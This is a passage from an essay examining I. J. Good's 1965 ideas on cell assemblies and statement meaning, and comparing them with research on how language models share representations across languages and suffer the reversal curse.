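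*Engram Memory Encoding and Retrieval* (2025), a review of research on memory traces, reports strong experimental support for Hebb's principle that a connection strengthens when one neuron repeatedly helps to fire another. His assemblies took longer to find. A 1956 simulation of 69 neurons failed to produce any with sustained activity, but *Benchmarking local Hebbian learning rules for memory storage and prototype extraction* (2026) lists later, more realistic simulations that succeeded. According to *Cortical cell assemblies and their underlying connectivity*, better recordings from the hippocampus revived the research, and new imaging methods then let experimenters detect assemblies in the auditory and visual cortex.

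Good's details have less support. *Adaptive communication between cell assemblies and “reader” neurons shapes flexible brain dynamics* calls the idea of assemblies as the basic unit of brain processing "increasingly influential", but puts their duration at a few dozen milliseconds at most. That is roughly a tenth of what Good assumed, and too short for one assembly to span a spoken word. Neuroscientists also find it hard to tell what assemblies represent in the higher areas of the cortex, where one would look for the meanings of sentences. *Out of the single‐neuron straitjacket* points out that neuroscientists do not all use the term "assembly" to mean the same thing.

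### Meaning as a change in the next thought

Hearing a statement sets off a sequence of assemblies in a person, and these leave subassemblies behind. Good suggests that the statement's meaning for that person is embodied in this residue, especially in the parts that last longest. Two statements are close in meaning if they leave similar residues, or if different residues have similar effects.

He also offers a formula, numbered 7.1 in the paper. Let T be the statement, A a possible next thought, S the sequence of thoughts so far, and G the person's frame of mind. The meaning of T consists of the values, for every A, S and G, of

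log [ P(A | S, G, told that T is true) / P(A | S, G, told that T is false) ]

Suppose a passenger hears that the ferry is late, and the probability that she next thinks of missing her bus is 0.20. If she had heard that the ferry was not late, the probability would have been 0.02. The ratio is 10, and the score for that thought is its natural logarithm, about 2.3. If a thought of lunch is equally likely either way, its score is zero. For the statement that the ferry is not late, every score has the opposite sign. The calculation resembles next-word prediction in a language model, though Good's probabilities are for thoughts in a brain.

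A second formula, 7.2, compares being told T with being told nothing:

log [ P(A | S, G, told that T is true) / P(A | S, G) ]

Good calls this the effectiveness of the statement, and rejects it as a measure of meaning because it depends on what the listener already believed. Suppose that, before the passenger hears the news, her chance of thinking about the bus is an average of the two probabilities above, weighted by how likely she thinks it is that the ferry is late. If she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it is late, her chance of thinking about the bus is 0.038, and the effectiveness of the news is about 1.7. If she is already 90 percent sure, her chance is 0.182, and the effectiveness is only about 0.09. Formula 7.1 gives 2.3 in both cases.

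Good's formula does not entirely remove prior belief. A passenger who has just watched the ferry arrive on time may respond to a report that it was late by wondering who got it wrong, and that thought depends on what she already knew. Good tries to exclude such cases by requiring that the listener have no reason to doubt the speaker. But then the formula has no clear value for "seven plus five is twelve", because nobody who can add would believe a speaker who denied it. The formula does allow mathematical theorems to differ in meaning, since different theorems lead to different thoughts, whereas logical equivalence makes them all mean the same thing.

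The formula is still a version of the behaviourists' view, with effects on thought in place of effects on action. It describes one person's meaning. Good suggested applying it to several people to get a shared meaning, or only to "literal-minded" people and robots to get a literal one. He also thought that a measure of causal influence might work better than a ratio of probabilities.

The machine would hold subassemblies, and their interactions would produce the probabilities. No machine could store the formula as a table, because the table would need a separate value for every combination of next thought, earlier thoughts and frame of mind. Good does not show how to derive the probabilities from the subassemblies, and he admits that his account of meaning in terms of subassemblies is less precise than he would like.

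## Did Good anticipate language-centred AI?

Most general-purpose AI now relies on language models, neural networks that learn to predict the next word or part of a word in a text. These systems get most of their general abilities from text, and people use them mainly through language. Good's pages on meaning therefore look more relevant now than in 1965, but few readers have discussed them.

### What readers have taken from the paper

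The paragraph on the intelligence explosion is "rarely left out" of discussions of AI, according to an article on Gizmodo. Yudkowsky quotes it, and so does the statistician David Donoho in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), where he remarks that Good "seems to anticipate hard takeoff", meaning sudden runaway growth in machine intelligence. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* quotes the same passage and credits the paper with originating that concept. A page of Good's sayings on organism.earth does include his sentences on economy and meaning, but only as quotations.

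In *Can machines become more intelligent than man?* (2016), Nigel Toon, writing for the AI chip company Graphcore, praises Good for foreseeing neural networks, highly parallel hardware and learning by reinforcement. Toon also says that Good in effect described backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks.

That last comparison goes too far. In Good's scheme, a connection that helps to activate or inhibit a neuron has a small chance of becoming one step stronger, and a connection that goes unused for a while has a small chance of becoming weaker. Backpropagation works out how much each connection contributed to the error in the network's output, which Good's rule does not do, and then adjusts all the connections to reduce that error.

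Toon does not mention language. It is hard to find a named author who credits Good with foreseeing language models, so the case that he did depends on the text of Good's 1965 paper.

### Good's machine and a language model

Good was right about the broad type of machine. Language models are very large neural networks that run on chips that do many calculations at once. He also guessed that builders could make up for poor design with size. He wrote that a well-designed machine of a billion components might be educable to ultraintelligence, but that a much more carelessly designed one of ten trillion might do equally well. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) describes how AI researchers later found that general methods with more computation and examples beat systems built on human expertise. Good's remark suggests something similar, though it is a single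 conjecture about components rather than data.

Good did not foresee how much text a language-centred AI would be trained on. His limit for a human lifetime was ten million statements, or 150 million words at fifteen words each. OLMo-7B, a fairly small language model, was trained on about 2.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than ten thousand times as much. Good expected a machine to learn from an instructor, as a child does.

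Good's best forecast was probably that a network could learn semantics without its designers writing the meanings in. Many researchers spent the following decades on the opposite approach. Pothos and Widdows recount that AI and computational linguistics concentrated on logic, syntax and hand-built representations of knowledge, and that today's language models use none of these techniques.

Good was much less accurate about how the learning would happen. He expected the machine to learn through rewards and punishments, and thought learning would be easier if it were "somewhat of a robot", perhaps with sight, touch and artificial limbs. It would get to know objects before words. Language models have no body and first learn by predicting text. Developers later use rewards to make the answers more useful, but by then the model has learned most of its language.

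Pothos and Widdows still consider embodiment essential to the highest human achievements, and list its absence as a limitation of chatbots. Even so, language models learned to write fluently and pass difficult examinations without first acquiring the physical skills of an ape, which Good had suspected would be most of the difficulty.

The layout of Good's machine looks more like that of current AI systems, many of which combine a language model with a search engine and the ability to run programs. He wanted the network to have an ordinary computer at its "beck and call" for operations that follow formal rules, along with a large but comparatively slow information-retrieval system.

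Good's formula 7.1, which defines a statement's meaning by its effect on the next thought, is the passage in the paper that most resembles language modelling. A researcher can calculate something very similar with a language model by giving it one text that contains the statement and another that contains its denial, then comparing the probability of each continuation in the two cases. But Good was describing a statement's effect on a mind that already understands language. He did not propose training a network to predict what comes next, which is the central idea of language modelling.

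Good knew about word prediction. In his section on cell assemblies, he notes that his account of recall could be adapted to a sequence of words that forms a Markov chain, in which the probability of each word depends only on the last few. He calls this a "well-known approximate model" and cites a 1951 paper by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, but does not develop the idea further. In the same paragraph he sets syntax aside for simplicity.

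Good's inference from "bus" and "fare" to "ferry" and "fare" comes closer to modern practice. Neural language models handle unfamiliar phrases in a broadly similar way, because they learn similar lists of numbers for words that people use in similar ways. Good applied this idea to pairs of associated words but did not extend it to predicting text.

He also expected the machine to have a short attention span. He thought a span of about twenty cell assemblies, roughly one sentence, was essential for intelligence, and that a machine might improve on this "somewhat" before reaching a limit set by cost. Current language models can take thousands of sentences into account at once.

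Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century was wrong too. Language models with broad abilities appeared only around 2020.

### Do language models economise on meaning?

Language models are not ultraintelligent in Good's sense, but they offer a partial test of his economy argument. If he was right, a network trained on text should learn to treat different wordings of a fact alike without being told to, and should store the fact only once.

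The evidence for the first part is fairly good. A language model processes text in layers, each of which produces a new list of numbers for every token. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) gave four models 5,260 English sentences with their Chinese translations and compared the lists. The lists for a sentence and its translation were more alike than those for unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. In a similar test with arithmetic, the list for "5+3" was closer to the one for "two plus six", which has the same value, than to those for sums with other values. The models also use this shared representation, since altering it using English changed their output for other kinds of input in predictable ways.

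This common ground favours a model's main language. When Llama-3, trained mainly on English, read 1,000 passages of Chinese, its later middle layers were closer to the English equivalent of the next word than to the Chinese word. A model trained mainly on Chinese leaned towards Chinese when it read English. Good had considered letting one standard sentence stand for all its equivalents, and a model's main language may play a loosely similar role.

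In a 2025 paper in the online series Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers at the AI company Anthropic studied one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and traced its features, which are patterns of internal activity that the researchers could match to concepts. Of 27 features in the groups that seemed to work across languages, 20 were active in all three cases. The overlap was far from complete, since only 10 of the 27 had enough influence to appear in the simplified diagrams of all three answers.

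The researchers then replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt. The model gave a suitable synonym in each language, although they had to turn the new features up to six times their normal strength. They concluded that the model has multilingual features, with English as its default output.

Anthropic reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model does. Good's argument might lead one to expect the reverse, because a smaller network has less room and so would benefit more from sharing. A likely explanation is that a network can share features only if it can recognise that two sentences mean the same thing, and larger networks are better at this.

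Context seems to help as well. In preliminary work, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, found that the last sentences of matching English and French paragraphs shared more features than the first sentences. In unrelated paragraphs, the last sentences shared fewer features than the first. They think the model builds a fuller understanding as it reads, much as Good's listener uses context to work out what she has heard.

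These experiments mostly compare languages, whereas Good's hundred wordings could all be in English. Translation is a demanding test in one respect, because an English sentence and its Chinese translation share almost no words that could make them look alike.

They also examine how a model handles text it is currently reading, whereas Good applied his largest saving, the factor of 10,000, to long-term recall. What language models retain from training is often tied to the form in which they learned it. In 2023 Berglund and colleagues described the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned "A is B" cannot reliably answer the reverse question. For example, a model trained on "Alice's husband is Bob" may fail to say who Bob's wife is. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that the test has to use the correct inverse relation,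 since merely swapping the names would produce "Bob's husband is Alice".

The two statements about Alice and Bob express the same proposition by Good's definition, so a system that stored propositions in its memory would answer both questions from one entry.

Better training reduces the problem. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, changed the training data of a model with a billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths) and raised its success on reversed questions from almost zero to 50 percent. Training models to fill in gaps anywhere in a text, using the words on both sides, also helps, but *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that some failures remain.

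A model that answers in both directions may have stored the fact twice. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested gap-filling methods on four sets of reversal questions and examined the models' internal representations. The methods worked only if training had made the model predict each of the two names. They found little sign of a single representation of the fact, and their measurements fitted two separate entries, one for each direction. This is the clearest evidence against Good's expectation, because the model gives the right answers without the economy he thought necessary.

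Two entries are still far fewer than a hundred. In Good's arithmetic, two propositions with two entries each would need four links instead of one, and the saving would fall from a factor of 10,000 to 2,500. Separate entries also make a fact harder to update. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* notes that an edit to a model can correct the answer in one direction but not the other.

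Some researchers think the reversal curse may be a failure of retrieval rather than storage. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) cites the finding that models which cannot produce a reversed answer can sometimes pick it from a list. Good would have recognised the difficulty, since he thought recall was harder to imitate than storage. His theory also implies something like the reversal curse. He thought the subassemblies left behind by a train of thought tend to activate the next thought rather than an earlier one, so he expected "little tendency to remember serial events in reverse time order". He did not discuss how a memory with this bias would hold propositions that have no direction.

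Research on single words also bears on economy of meaning. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 language models with classic psychological data on 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture. They used a computer to sort each model's representations into groups. In each model's best layer, the groups matched human categories with an average score of about 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models did worse on typicality, which is how good an example of its category an item is. A robin, for instance, is a more typical bird than a penguin. For most models, the correlation with human typicality ratings was below 0.2. Good's account of cows, in which an object scores higher the more cow-like qualities it has, would predict a closer match.

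Shani and colleagues also measured economy directly, by adding two quantities:

L = I(X;C) + β × (average squared distance of items from the centre of their group)

The first term is the number of bits an item's group gives about which item it is. For eight words, this is 1 bit if they form two groups of four and 3 bits if each word has its own group. The second term measures how much the members of a group differ, and β sets its weight. A low total means that there are few groups and that the members of each are similar.

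The models' groups scored lower than human categories, so by this measure the models are more economical than people. Part of the gap may come from the method, because the sorting program is designed to keep the distances within each group small. The result is compatible with Good's remark that human economy "is not parsimonious". But the researchers found no significant relation between how economically a model grouped words and its performance on a general test of knowledge and reasoning.

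Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, make a stronger case for language than Good did. They argue that words are compact representations worked out by generations of speakers. Almost everyone can learn number words, though few people could invent them. People without number words struggle to keep track of exact quantities, even in a society that uses numbers. A network that learns to predict text well would therefore pick up a compressed model of the world as people describe it.

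Good's economy comes from discarding the wording once the listener has the meaning, whereas Lupyan and colleagues find the economy in the vocabulary itself. Good came close to their view when he suggested that having the word "vehicle" helps a brain to form the general idea, and when he wondered whether natural language was essential to scientific imagination. He did not connect either remark with his argument about storage.

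Fedorenko and colleagues argue that language serves communication rather than thought, because the brain's language areas show little activity during many kinds of reasoning. Lupyan and colleagues reply that language may shape abilities that later work without it. They predict that AI trained without language would struggle with analogy and with understanding other minds, but say the most direct test would be to systematically compare networks trained with and without language.

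### Earlier ideas and Good's influence

Several ideas that seem prophetic in Good's paper were already in print. In 1948 Shannon described artificial English in which the choice of each letter or word depends on those before it. Researchers now call such schemes n-gram models, Pothos and Widdows note, and Shannon, who made his samples by hand from random pages of books, understood both their possibilities and their limits. He therefore has a much better claim than Good to the idea of modelling language by prediction.

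In 1950 Turing proposed a "child machine" that would start with the ability to learn and acquire the rest through training. Pothos and Widdows say that language models work much as Turing suggested, with great computing resources, few built-in procedures and a mass of examples. Turing also made typed conversation the test of a machine's intelligence, and thought that a machine could be educated without legs or eyes, as Helen Keller had learned without sight or hearing. This child machine is closer to a language model than Good's robot is. Good had worked under Turing and makes the same comparison with a child, but his references do not include Turing's paper.

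In his account of word meanings, Good drew on the work of the Cambridge Language Research Unit, led by the linguist and philosopher Margaret Masterman. Her group used a thesaurus for machine translation in the 1950s. If several words in a sentence appeared under the same thesaurus heading, that heading was a clue to which sense of each word the writer intended. Good cites two of the unit's reports, though not Masterman herself, and says that his procedure for finding clumps is closest to one by Roger Needham, who wrote one of the reports. Good added the logarithms and the balancing of rows and columns.

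Resemblance to later work does not show that Good influenced it, and there is no obvious trail of citations from his pages on meaning to language modelling. Pothos and Widdows trace language models from Shannon's statistics through early neural networks, the word vectors of 1960s document retrieval and backpropagation to the attention mechanism of 2017, which lets a model weigh each part of a text against the others. Good does not appear in that history, and Deerwester and colleagues did not cite him for latent semantic analysis.

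Good did influence language modelling through a different paper. In 1953 he published a method, based on an idea of Turing's, for estimating the probability of things that have not yet appeared in a sample. If 600 words occur exactly once in a text of 10,000 words, the chance that the next word will be new is about 600/10,000, or 6 percent. Designers of n-gram models needed such estimates because even a huge collection of text lacks most possible word sequences, and Good–Turing estimation became a standard tool. Slava Katz at IBM used it in a 1987 language model for speech recognition.

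In the 1965 paper, Good calls estimating the probabilities of events that have never occurred one of the main difficulties of information retrieval, and says he expects these probabilities to matter for intelligence. Neural language models, which have since largely replaced n-gram models, do not need his method for estimating them because they learn to generalise from similar words.
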